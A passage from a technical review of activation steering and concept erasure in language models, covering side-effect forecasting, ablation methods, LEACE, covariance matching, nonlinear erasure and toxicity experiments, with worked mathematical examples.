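The design also makes some kinds of damage hard to detect. If steering harms an ability equally in both directions, a straight line fitted from negative to positive strengths has a slope of zero. Among the significant pairs, allowing the line to curve raised the explained share of variance by a median of only 6 to 7.5 percentage points, but this check leaves out pairs in which all the damage was symmetric. Ong and colleagues also limited the strengths to keep the text from degenerating, for instance by allowing its perplexity under the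 unsteered model to rise by at most 20 per cent. The matrix therefore describes mild steering and provides little evidence about the breakdown that strong edits cause.

### Forecasting side effects with a linear map

A common way to predict side effects is to compute the cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Ong and colleagues found that it explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several variants, which adjusts for how activations naturally vary together, explained 23 per cent. It performed best on the Gemma models, but its advantage nearly vanished when one component that the vectors share was removed.

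Cosine similarity is the same from A to B as from B to A, so it cannot capture effects that differ by direction. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

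A linear network can also produce such asymmetry, because the direction that causes a behaviour can differ from the one that reveals it. The asymmetry therefore does not by itself show that there are nonlinear interactions. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of zero, and the best linear readouts of A and B are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1, but steering towards A also raises B by 0.5, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5.

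Ong and colleagues built their forecast on this distinction. They first trained a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour, which predicts its rating from the activations at a later layer. They then fitted a matrix W, the propagation map, that predicts those later activations from the activations at the edited layer, four or five layers earlier. The forecast for vector vᵢ and behaviour j is the inner product

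M̂_ij = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ.

Both parts come from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model, whereas measuring the full matrix took about 128,000 steered ones.

Among the 10 per cent of effects that the forecast ranked as largest, it predicted the correct sign 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. This favours a largely linear account, because the forecast uses no information about how steered activations behave. It assumes that an added vector passes through the network in the same way as natural differences between texts. If most side effects came from nonlinear parts of the network responding to unnatural activations, the forecast should predict their sign little better than guessing.

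Cosine similarity predicted the sign of the effects about as well as the propagation map did, so the result isn't specific to the map. In its own top tenth of predictions, cosine similarity had the correct sign in 66, 75 and 67 per cent of cases on the three models, against 68, 78 and 71 per cent for the map, and these differences are within sampling error. The map was better at ranking all the effects of a vector, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Both are well below the correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 that repeating the measurement itself would give.

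Much of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues ran the steered model and gave the probes the actual change in activations, the forecasts improved little or not at all. But when they refitted the linear readouts to measured side effects and tested them on vectors left out of the fit, the rank correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A linear rule can therefore predict side effects much better than the original probes did, but fitting it this way requires measuring side effects, which the forecasts were meant to make unnecessary.

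Small edits to any smooth function have nearly linear effects, so this evidence mainly concerns the mild strengths tested. Averages over 96 prompts can also hide differences between prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions and found that the effect on the target behaviour varied between examples. Steering was more reliable when activations for and against the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that a single direction often approximates a behaviour poorly. Editing along such a direction could also have irregular side effects, but Braun's thesis is about the intended effect.

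### Moving tokens that need no correction

Most steering vectors act on every token, whether or not it shows the unwanted behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares this with two selective methods on Llama-3.3-70B. The system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and steering was meant to restore honesty or compassion.

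All three methods use the same direction, which comes from a linear probe. Let ρ be a token's projection onto that direction and m the probe's decision boundary.

- SwFC adds the same vector to every token.
- StTP edits only tokens with ρ below m, and moves each of them to the same target value s.
- StMP edits the same tokens, but adds 2α(m − ρ) to the projection, so tokens close to the boundary move only a little.

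The table shows ratings out of 100 and the change in MMLU from an unsteered score of 82.2.

| Method | Honesty (24 unsteered) | MMLU | Compassion (25 unsteered) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwFC | 75 | −13 | 78 | −7 |
| StTP | 77 | −16 | 75 | −4 |
| StMP | 62 | −3 | 71 | 0 |

The experimenters attribute the 16-point loss to over-steering. On Llama, many neutral tokens, such as those in exam questions, lie near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP treats them as dishonest.

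This cannot be only a matter of which tokens the methods select. StTP and StMP use the same boundary at the same layer, so on a given exam question they edit exactly the same tokens. They differ in how far they move them. Suppose that the boundary is at 0, the target is 10 and α is 4, the value StMP used for honesty. A neutral token at −0.1 moves by 10.1 under StTP but by only 0.8 under StMP. For a clearly dishonest token at −1, the distances are 11 and 8. The real target was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations above the mean for honest responses. (These are standard deviations of averages over whole responses, which usually vary less than single tokens.)

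StMP also increased honesty less than StTP did, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. But it lost 0.09 MMLU points for each point of honesty gained, compared with 0.31 for StTP and 0.25 for SwFC. When steering for compassion, StMP lost almost no MMLU points and increased compassion nearly as much as the others did.

The 16-point loss did not recur on Qwen3.6-27B, where StTP stayed within 0.6 points of the unsteered score. The experimenters take this as support for their explanation, since where neutral tokens fall relative to the boundary can differ between models. A more direct test would be to keep the target the same on Llama, lower the boundary until StTP no longer steers the neutral tokens, and check whether the loss disappears.

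In a further test on Llama, the experimenters steered the model against toxicity and compared its answers to ordinary requests with those of the unsteered model. SwFC, StTP and StMP reduced toxicity by similar amounts. A win rate of 50 per cent means no loss in answer quality. At the strength that worked best against toxicity, SwFC's answers won only 6 per cent of the time, while the win rates for StTP and StMP stayed between 44 and 53 per cent at every strength.

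Changes in dependence explain these results poorly. SwFC only shifts the mean and changes no covariances, yet it lost 13 points under honesty steering. StMP lost the least, even though it drastically changes the distribution along its direction. At α = 4, it moves every token below the boundary to seven times its original distance above it, which also reverses the order of those tokens along that direction.

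### Ablation as a test of dependence

Ablation replaces the output of one network component, such as an attention head, to find out how much the network relies on that component. The choice of replacement matters here because only some replacements preserve the component's own distribution.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares several ablation methods on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The loss measures how far the model's predictions move from its original ones. The last column gives the loss for the median component, as a multiple of the loss under optimal ablation.

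| Replacement | Component's own distribution | Relation to the other components | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | constant | removed | 9.0 |
| Mean over all prompts | constant | removed | 3.0 |
| Value from a random prompt (resampling) | unchanged | broken | 5.6 |
| Value from the same sentence with other names | similar | partly kept | 1.1 |
| Constant that minimises the loss (optimal) | constant | removed | 1 |

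Optimal ablation replaces an activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do better, because the loss of a random replacement is an average over the values it can take, and that average cannot be lower than the loss of the best single value. The constant contains no information about the input, so if another replacement has a higher loss, the difference must come from something other than missing information. Li and Janson call this extra harm spoofing. The replacement can make the network treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with other components and lead to activations that never occurred in training.

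Conflict between components is a form of broken dependence, and resampling seems to isolate it by keeping the component's own distribution. In fact, resampling is also a larger edit than mean ablation. If X′ is an independent draw from the same distribution as X, then

average of (X′ − X)² = 2 Var(X), while average of (mean − X)² = Var(X).

If the loss grew with the square of the edit's size, resampling would do twice as much harm as mean ablation even if dependence did not matter. The measured ratio is about 1.9, so edit size could explain most of the gap. The quadratic approximation is rough, though, because it wrongly implies that the mean is the best constant to substitute.

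The results with matched sentences are more suggestive. Values from these sentences are natural, like those from random prompts, but most of each value also fits the rest of the sentence. The loss falls from 5.6 with random prompts to 1.1 with matched sentences, perhaps because the values agree better with the other components. But they also retain information about the input and are probably closer to the original values, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of dependence.

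Zero ablation is even harder to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more components to keep its performance when the discarded ones were set to zero instead of their mean values. The proposed reason is that zeros give later components inputs unlike their usual ones.

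#### Features that cancel

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a case in which ablating a feature seems to do harm because it leaves part of the remaining features uncancelled. They trained sparse autoencoders on ten language models, in whose middle layers massive activations put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. The autoencoders often rebuilt that direction by adding several features whose components in other directions cancelled out. For example, the features (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) add up to (2, 0), but removing one of them leaves an unwanted 0.5 or −0.5 in the second coordinate.

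In GPT-2, removing one feature could raise perplexity by 17 per cent. Delisle and Tan then removed only the part of each feature that lay outside the dominant direction. Across four models, this reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average increase in loss for the 50 most important features. This would be expected if these parts normally cancel across features and the harm comes from leaving some uncancelled. However, the autoencoder produces these features, and the model's own units may not cancel in the same way.

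#### Perturbations of equal size

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared two edits of the same size in image classifiers. The first replaced the output of one block at a time with its mean. The second took the change this makes to the activations and shuffled it across units before adding it. The shuffled change has the same length at every token and enters at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed.

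In the smallest MambaVision model, a real ablation lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled changes did nearly the same damage, with an average difference of 0.016 points and a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to 0.016 for the real effect relative to the shuffled one. The size and place of the change therefore explained most of the damage in this model. In some layers of DeiT-Small, another image classifier, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. In its first layer, the shuffled ablation did more damage, lowering accuracy by 10.1 points compared with 1.4 for the real one. Edits of equal length can thus have very different effects, depending on the network and the layer.

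Kousar and Zia also edited many blocks at once. They either shuffled each block's change differently or used the same shuffle for all blocks in a stage, which kept the changes aligned with one another.

| Blocks edited in the smallest model | Separate shuffles | One shuffle per stage | Real ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Mamba blocks | −1.27 | −1.80 | −3.90 |
| All attention blocks | −4.22 | −7.81 | −20.6 |

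Each block's change has the same length in the first two columns, so the difference between the columns comes from the alignment between changes. Keeping the alignment nearly doubled the loss for attention blocks, but aligned changes add up as they pass through the network, which makes the total edit larger. In the largest model, alignment made no difference. The experiment therefore shows that the relation between edits can matter, but it doesn't show that breaking the natural dependence between units does harm.

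### An experiment that varies only the dependence

A cleaner test would keep each unit's marginal distribution and the size of the edit fixed, and change only how units vary together. Resampling a group of units can do this. The experimenter runs the model on an exam question and replaces the values of, say, 50 units at one layer with values from other texts. In one condition, all 50 values come from the same token of the same text. In the other, each value comes from a different text.

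Every unit keeps its marginal distribution in both conditions. The average squared size of the edit is also the same, because it is a sum with one term per unit:

2 Var(X₁) + 2 Var(X₂) + ... + 2 Var(X₅₀).

Using a single donor or separate donors removes the original values and breaks the group's relation to the remaining units, but only a single donor preserves the dependence within the group. In the earlier example of two units that nearly cancel, the average squared edit is 4 either way, but only separate donors raise the variance of their difference.

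If breaking the dependence between units is harmful, the loss should rise as the number of donors increases from 1 to 50. The rise should be steep for strongly dependent units and close to zero for nearly independent ones. If only the size of the edit matters, the number of donors should make little difference.

The comparison needs several controls. A single donor supplies coherent but wrong information, and the model may act on it, which would hide the benefit of intact dependence. Choosing donors from questions with the same correct answer would reduce this problem. Massive activations also need special treatment, because separate donors would scatter their joint spikes across tokens and might severely impair the model for reasons largely unrelated to ordinary features. Edits with the same average size can still differ in length, so the comparison should also match the distribution of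 lengths.

Kousar and Zia come close to this design with their shared and separate shuffles, but they shuffle changes to whole blocks and do not preserve each unit's marginal distribution. It is unclear whether anyone has run the donor experiment on a language model.

Even a clear result would show only that broken dependence can do harm, since full resampling is far more drastic than most steering. To estimate the harm from an actual edit, the experimenter could use separate donors on only a small share of tokens, and adjust that share until the covariances change as much as they do under Linear-AcT. The experimenter could then compare the resulting loss with Linear-AcT's side effects.

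Mean shifts need a different test because they can only move units to rare combinations. One option is to reverse the sign of a steering vector's entries at randomly chosen units. This changes the Mahalanobis distance, as the example of two correlated units showed, but not the vector's length or how far each unit moves. Because it also changes which features the vector overlaps with, the experimenter would need to try many sign patterns and check whether Mahalanobis distance still predicts the loss among vectors with similar forecasts from the propagation map.

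## When can the concept still be recovered after the edit?

A probe can recover a concept if activations with and without the concept follow different distributions and the probe is of a type that can detect the difference. At best, a coordinate-wise edit makes the marginal distributions the same, so any information in the dependence between units remains. Newer methods come close to hiding a concept from all the probes tested so far, but they usually lose other information.

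### A concept stored only in dependence

Suppose half of all texts have the concept, and two units, X₁ and X₂, are each standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9 on texts with the concept and −0.9 on texts without it. Each unit has the same distribution on both kinds of text, so the coordinate-wise transport map is the identity and the edit changes nothing. The two kinds of text also have equal means, so a trained linear probe gives every text a probability of one half. But the concept can still be predicted from the sign of the product X₁X₂, because the units usually have the same sign when the concept is present and opposite signs when it is absent.

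To find out how often this works, write X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normals and ρ is the correlation. Every angle θ of the point (Z₁, Z₂) is equally likely. X₁ has the sign of cos θ, and X₂ has the sign of sin(θ + arcsin ρ). Both are positive when θ lies between −arcsin ρ and π/2, an arc of length π/2 + arcsin ρ, and both are negative on the opposite arc. Dividing the two arcs by the full circle gives

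P(same sign) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The two units have the same sign with probability 0.856 when ρ = 0.9, and opposite signs with the same probability when ρ = −0.9, so the rule is right on 85.6 per cent of texts. No probe can do better, because the ratio of the density for ρ = 0.9 to the density for ρ = −0.9 is exp(2ρx₁x₂/(1 − ρ²)) with ρ = 0.9, which exceeds 1 exactly when x₁x₂ is positive.

Much smaller differences in correlation can also reveal a concept if they occur in many pairs of units. If a pair's correlation is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the concept, that pair alone identifies the concept only 53 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two activations in each of 100 independent pairs and adding up the products raises this to about 84 per cent.

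### Guardedness and the LEACE theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines activations as guarding a concept against a family of probes if no probe in the family has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Linear guardedness means that this holds for linear probes and every convex loss, such as cross-entropy. (A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses.) The paper proves that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

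One direction of the proof uses the convexity of the loss. Within each class, a probe's average loss is at least the loss of its average output. A linear probe's average output depends only on the class mean, so if the classes have equal means, they have the same average output. Always guessing that output therefore does at least as well as using the probe.

In the other direction, suppose that the means μ₁ (with the concept) and μ₀ (without it) differ, and start from the best constant guess, which is the share p of texts with the concept. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the probe's weights is then

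p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁).

This is not zero, so moving the weights slightly in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

The theorem is about loss and does not always carry over to accuracy. In the example, X₁ + X₂ has a variance of 3.8 with the concept and 0.2 without it, so the rule "present if the sum exceeds 0.79" is right on 65 per cent of texts, even though it is linear and the means are equal. Ordinary training would not find this rule, because the constant guess already has the lowest possible cross-entropy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear score can also still be useful for ranking texts when the means are equal. They also warn against the common check of testing a linear probe on the data used to equalise the means. A fully trained probe is at chance on that data by construction, so its failure there is no evidence about new data.

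The LEACE method achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change to the activations. It rescales the activations to vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that correlates with the concept, and reverses the rescaling. In the example, no direction correlates with the concept, so LEACE does not change the activations.

The convexity argument also covers some nonlinear probes. If each unit has the same marginal distribution in both classes, a probe of the form f₁(x₁) + ... + f_d(x_d), where each f can be any function, has the same average output in both classes and cannot do better than a constant guess. To use the dependence between units, a probe has to combine them in some other way, for example by multiplying them.

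| Equal in both classes | Probes that cannot beat a constant guess | Edit with this aim |
|---|---|---|
| Means | linear | LEACE, mean matching |
| Marginal distributions | sums of separate curves, one per unit | exact coordinate-wise transport map |
| Means and covariances | linear and quadratic | MiMiC |
| Joint distribution | all | nonlinear erasure |

Matching covariances would hide the concept in the example, but not in every case. Suppose three units each take the values 1 and −1 at random, except that their product is always 1 with the concept and −1 without it. Any two of the units are independent whether or not the concept is present, so the means, marginal distributions and covariances are the same with and without it, but the product of all three units still identifies the concept every time.

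### Matching covariances in biographies

In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested mean matching and MiMiC, their method for matching means and covariances, on short biographies from the web. The task was to predict which of 28 professions a person had from a language model's activations, with as little influence from gender as possible. They used a small neural network to predict each person's gender from the activations, with 96.8 per cent accuracy. They then moved the activations of the people it classified as men towards the distribution for women, and trained a linear classifier on the edited activations to predict profession.

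They measured bias with the true positive rate, the share of people in a profession whom the classifier assigns to it correctly. If g is the difference between this rate for women and for men, the overall gap is

√((g₁² + g₂² + ... + g₂₈²)/28).

| Edit | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: gap | Llama 2 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.799 | 0.168 | 0.676 | 0.143 | 0.786 |
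| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.795 |
| Mean matching | 0.141 | 0.797 | 0.094 | 0.670 | 0.139 | 0.797 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.093 | 0.785 | 0.070 | 0.660 | 0.085 | 0.783 |

Mean matching reduced the gap by 9 per cent on BERT and 3 per cent on Llama 2, but by 44 per cent on GPT-2. Matching covariances as well reduced it by 40 to 58 per cent on all three models, and accuracy was 0.3 to 1.6 points lower than with the unedited activations.

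At first sight it is odd that a linear classifier can still treat men and women differently when their means are equal. The reason is that the gap compares men and women within the same profession, while the edit equalises their means across all professions. He and colleagues proved that the two goals conflict. Suppose that, after an edit, male and female nurses have the same mean m₁, and that men and women in all other professions have the same mean m₀. If nurses make up a share π_F of the women and π_M of the men, the overall means of women and men differ by

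(π_F − π_M)(m₁ − m₀).

Suppose an edit leaves no gender difference among nurses or among other people. Because nursing is more common among women, the overall means for women and men can then be equal only if nurses and other people also have the same mean, which would prevent a linear probe from telling them apart. An edit that equalises the overall means and keeps nurses recognisable to a linear probe must therefore leave a gender difference within at least one of the two groups. He and colleagues confirmed this on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. In all four models, information about the erased attribute remained after LEACE within groups that shared the other attribute.

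The biography results do not show how much of the bias came from dependence between units, because matching the covariance matrix changes each unit's variance as well as the covariances between units. Singh and colleagues did not include the natural control, a coordinate-wise edit that matches only means and variances.

#### Bias by neighbours

Activations can still cluster by gender when their means are equal, a problem known as bias by neighbours. Singh and colleagues define its expected size by comparing the average squared distance between two activations of the same class with that between two of different classes. They proved that this difference is zero after MiMiC. For independent draws X and X′ from one class and Y from the other, it equals

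E‖X − X′‖² − E‖X − Y‖² = V_X − V_Y − ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖²,

where V is the sum of the variances of all units. Covariances do not appear in the formula, so a coordinate-wise edit that matches means and variances achieves the same result. In the example with correlations of 0.9 and −0.9, the difference is zero before any edit. Even so, given enough data, at least 75 per cent of nearest neighbours would share the concept, by a standard bound on nearest-neighbour classifiers.

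Singh and colleagues therefore also took 1,000 random biographies and counted how many of the 128 activations most similar to each belonged to someone of the same gender. After MiMiC, about 52 per cent did, which they take to be chance because 52 per cent of the biographies are of men. But two random biographies would share a gender about 50 per cent of the time (0.52² + 0.48²), so a little clustering may remain. The result is still better evidence than the theorem, because it tests nearby activations directly.

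### Erasing a concept from nonlinear probes

An early approach was to compute a fixed set of nonlinear features from the activations and apply linear erasure to those features. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) found that this can stop the type of nonlinear probe it was built for from recovering the concept, but not other types. The three-unit example shows why, since the erasure removes nothing if the features include products of two units but not of three.

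Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare whole distributions instead. Their method, LEOPARD, projects the activations onto a smaller space, which it chooses to make the two classes as alike as possible. It measures the remaining difference with the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = A₁₁ + A₀₀ − 2A₁₀,

where A₁₁ is the average similarity of two activations with the concept, A₀₀ that of two without it, and A₁₀ that of one of each. The similarity of x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), and with this choice the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. (Using squared distance in place of this similarity would detect only a difference in means.) The best version first applies a form of LEACE, because matching distributions approximately can leave a small difference in means.

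Before the edit, a nonlinear probe identified gender from BERT encodings of biographies with 99.4 per cent accuracy. Always guessing the more common gender is 53.5 per cent accurate.

| Dimensions kept, out of 768 | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no edit) | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Hiding gender almost completely lowered profession accuracy by 26 points. Part of the drop comes from restricting the edit to a projection, which has to discard whole directions even if they carry gender only in combination with others.

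*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) drops that restriction. Obliviator trains a series of small neural networks, each transforming the output of the one before. The training objective penalises any covariance between smooth functions of the new activations and functions of the concept. If the set of functions is rich enough and no such pair covaries, the activations and the concept are independent. Other terms in the objective preserve information about the original activations and, where labels exist, about the main task.

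Akbari and colleagues tested the edited representations with several nonlinear probes and reported the accuracy of the most successful one. After Obliviator, that accuracy was close to chance on biographies and on two sets of tweets. After the best earlier methods in their comparison, which did not include LEOPARD, it was still 8 to 14 points above chance.

Results like these depend heavily on the probe. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that after editing with an earlier method, KRaM, a probe could predict gender from BERT representations of biographies at only 2.9 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues found that no earlier method, including KRaM, came within 8 points of chance on the same kind of data. Implementation may explain some of the difference, but a low score from one nonlinear probe is weak evidence that a concept is gone.

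The accuracy lost to erasure also varies between language models. When profession labels were available, Obliviator hid gender in activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model with only a mild loss of profession accuracy, while BERT and GPT-2 lost more. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss may reflect how a model mixes the two concepts more than a real link between them. Some loss is still unavoidable when the concepts are associated. If activations are independent of gender, any classifier that uses only them must assign "nurse" to men and women at the same rate, so it must make mistakes if women are more likely than men to be nurses.

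#### An upper limit on what can remain

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a general limit. Let X be the original activation, A the concept and Z the edited activation, which the edit computes from X alone. If Z contains no information about A, then

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A).

I(Z; X) is the information that the edited activation Z retains about the original activation X, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X when the concept A is known. For example, if there are four equally likely activations, two with the concept and two without it, the original contains 2 bits of information and perfect erasure can keep at most 1 bit.

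An edit can reach the limit by pairing each activation that has the concept with one that lacks it and sending both to the same value. This works if the two classes have the same list of probabilities. Otherwise, the method in *Fundamental Limits* still erases the concept but falls short of the limit. In simulations, LEACE kept much of the original information but left the concept recoverable. Two earlier nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost most of the other information.

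However, the number of bits an edit keeps is a poor measure of its effect on off-target abilities. Suppose that each class in the four-activation example contains one text about law and one about medicine. Pairing texts on the same topic keeps the topic and pairing law with medicine destroys it, but both edits keep exactly 1 bit. Optimal transport favors pairs that are close together, which helps if nearby activations tend to have similar meanings.

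### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Most steering edits remove no information. If an edit adds the same vector to every text's activations, or multiplies each unit by a positive factor, a probe trained on the edited activations can undo the change and detect the concept as well as before. To make the class means equal, an edit must either change the classes differently, as in the biography experiment, or discard a direction, as LEACE does.

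Steering can still change behaviour because the later layers keep the weights they learned on unedited activations. They are like a probe trained before the edit, which may fail even though the information is still there. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found a similar effect in networks that learn one task after another. Many concepts that seemed lost after a new task could be read again once a linear map translated the activations back.

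Steering can also succeed even if the concept is still readable after the edit. Singh and colleagues note that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might write more toxic text.

A model cannot use a concept that its activations contain no information about. Belrose and colleagues justify erasure on this basis, but the failure of a family of probes guarantees that the model can't use the concept only if those probes are at least as expressive as the rest of the model. Later, nonlinear layers may therefore use the concept even when a linear probe performs at chance, and a successful probe doesn't show that they use it.

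Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, provide a clear case in which edits leave the same information readable but affect the model's use of it differently. They compared three projections that remove the same linear information about a concept: LEACE, the older SAL, and their own SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), which also preserves the covariance between the activations and a second concept. They proved that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after all three.

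These edits are not interchangeable when the language model's weights are fixed. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models and prompted them with openings such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and another for how strongly its meaning does, as with "waiter" and "waitress". They aimed to remove the stereotype's influence and keep that of the meaning. The table shows the factor by which a one-point increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word, where 1 means no influence.

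| Edit | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: meaning | Llama 2 13B: stereotype | Llama 2 13B: meaning | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.84 | 20.20 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.84 | 4.81 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 16.32 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.81 | 33.24 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits removed the stereotype's influence and slightly overcorrected for it. But the influence of meaning, which the edits were not meant to change, fell by more than half under SAL and rose by more than half under SPLINCE in both Llama 2 models. SPLINCE therefore preserved a covariance but changed how much the models used it.

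Linear erasure works well at the last layer because the model computes its word scores there almost linearly. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where the remaining layers can combine units in nonlinear ways. Testing whether those layers use a concept stored in the dependence between units would require changing the dependence and watching the output. In the example with correlations of 0.9 and −0.9, reversing the sign of one unit exchanges the two correlations without changing either marginal distribution. If the output then changed as though the concept had appeared or disappeared, the model would be using the dependence. If the output stayed the same, the concept could still be read from the units, but the model would not be using it.

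## Do edits that model dependence do less damage?

Edits that model the dependence between units sometimes do less damage than simpler edits. In GPT-2 large, matching covariances reduced toxicity more than a mean shift did, but it also raised perplexity more. In a small subspace of a vision-language model, matching covariances did better than a mean shift on both the intended effect and a test of general ability. Few studies compare the side effects of edits that achieve the same intended effect. Modelling dependence also takes far more data than editing each unit separately.

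### How much data does dependence take?

A stretch-and-shift edit for one layer of Gemma-2-2B has 4,608 parameters. Covariance matching needs two covariance matrices for that layer, one for the source and one for the target, and each has 2,655,360 distinct entries. Five hundred sentences with one activation vector each provide 1,152,000 values, less than half the number of entries in one matrix.

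A sample this small badly distorts the estimate. Suppose all 2,304 units are independent Gaussians with variance 1, so the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 500 sentences, the estimated variance is 0 in 1,805 directions and typically between about 1.3 and 9.9 in the other 499. An edit based on such estimates would correct differences between source and target that do not exist. Using many tokens from each text helps. With 30,000 independent tokens, the range would narrow to between about 0.5 and 1.6, but tokens from the same text are not independent, so the real gain is smaller.

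Shrinkage makes the estimate less extreme by mixing it with a matrix that has equal variances and no covariances:

new Σ = (1 − ρ)Σ + ρvI.

Here v is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier Gaussian example, estimating one source variance as 0.05 instead of 0.1 raised the edit's stretch factor from the correct 3 to 4.2. Shrinking both matrices with ρ = 0.05 brings it back to 3.1. But if the estimate had been the correct 0.1, the same shrinkage would have lowered the factor to 2.5. Shrinkage prevents large errors but introduces a systematic bias, and at ρ = 1 the edit no longer depends on correlations.

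Another option is to edit only a few directions, so that there are fewer covariances to estimate. A covariance matrix for 32 directions has 528 distinct entries, which can be estimated well from a few thousand examples. Singh and colleagues used a milder version of this in their biography experiment, reducing Llama 2's activation vectors to 768 dimensions before matching covariances. They could discard the remaining dimensions because only a profession classifier used the result. A steered language model uses the whole vector, so a subspace edit has to leave the other directions unchanged. The edit then changes the covariances between edited and unedited directions without matching them to the target.

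### Covariance matching and toxicity in GPT-2

In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested whether MiMiC, their covariance-matching edit, makes GPT-2 large less toxic. They fitted MiMiC and a mean shift to the last-token activations of comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. As the model generated text, they edited its last-layer activations whenever these were closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one.

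The model generated 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The expected maximum toxicity is the score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts. A larger model, GPT-2 XL, computed the perplexity of the text, and the last column gives the number of different words as a share of the tokens.

| Edit | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxic share | Perplexity | Different words |
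|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 | 0.58 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 | 0.58 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 | 0.54 |

For every 0.01 by which expected maximum toxicity fell, perplexity rose by 0.56 with mean matching and 0.60 with covariance matching (MiMiC). If restoring natural covariances protected fluency, the rise should have been smaller with covariance matching. The result shows no sign of that protection, but it does not show that MiMiC is worse, because a stronger mean shift might have done about as much damage. Toxicity can be lowered without such a rise in perplexity: DExperts, a method that relies on fine-tuned models, reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.21 at a perplexity of 27.2.

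This is a limited test of the hypothesis about dependence. Singh and colleagues edited the last layer, after which the model only computes word scores, so it could not detect damage that arises when later layers combine edited units. They also fitted the edits to the ends of finished comments but applied them at every step of writing, and they suggest that this mismatch is one reason MiMiC fell short of the best methods. The mismatch could affect covariance matching more than a mean shift. A mean shift adds the same vector to every activation it edits, while MiMiC also transforms each activation's deviation from the mean, so a poorly fitting matrix does the most harm to activations far from the mean.

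Accounting for covariances made little difference in another experiment by Singh and colleagues. They moved Llama 2's activations for tweets in Standard American English towards those for African-American English, then trained a classifier to predict sentiment. The edits with and without covariances reduced the classifier's dialect bias by a similar amount and had similar effects on its accuracy. When positive tweets were equally common in both dialects, accuracy fell from 75.9 to 75.1 per cent.

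### Transport between clusters

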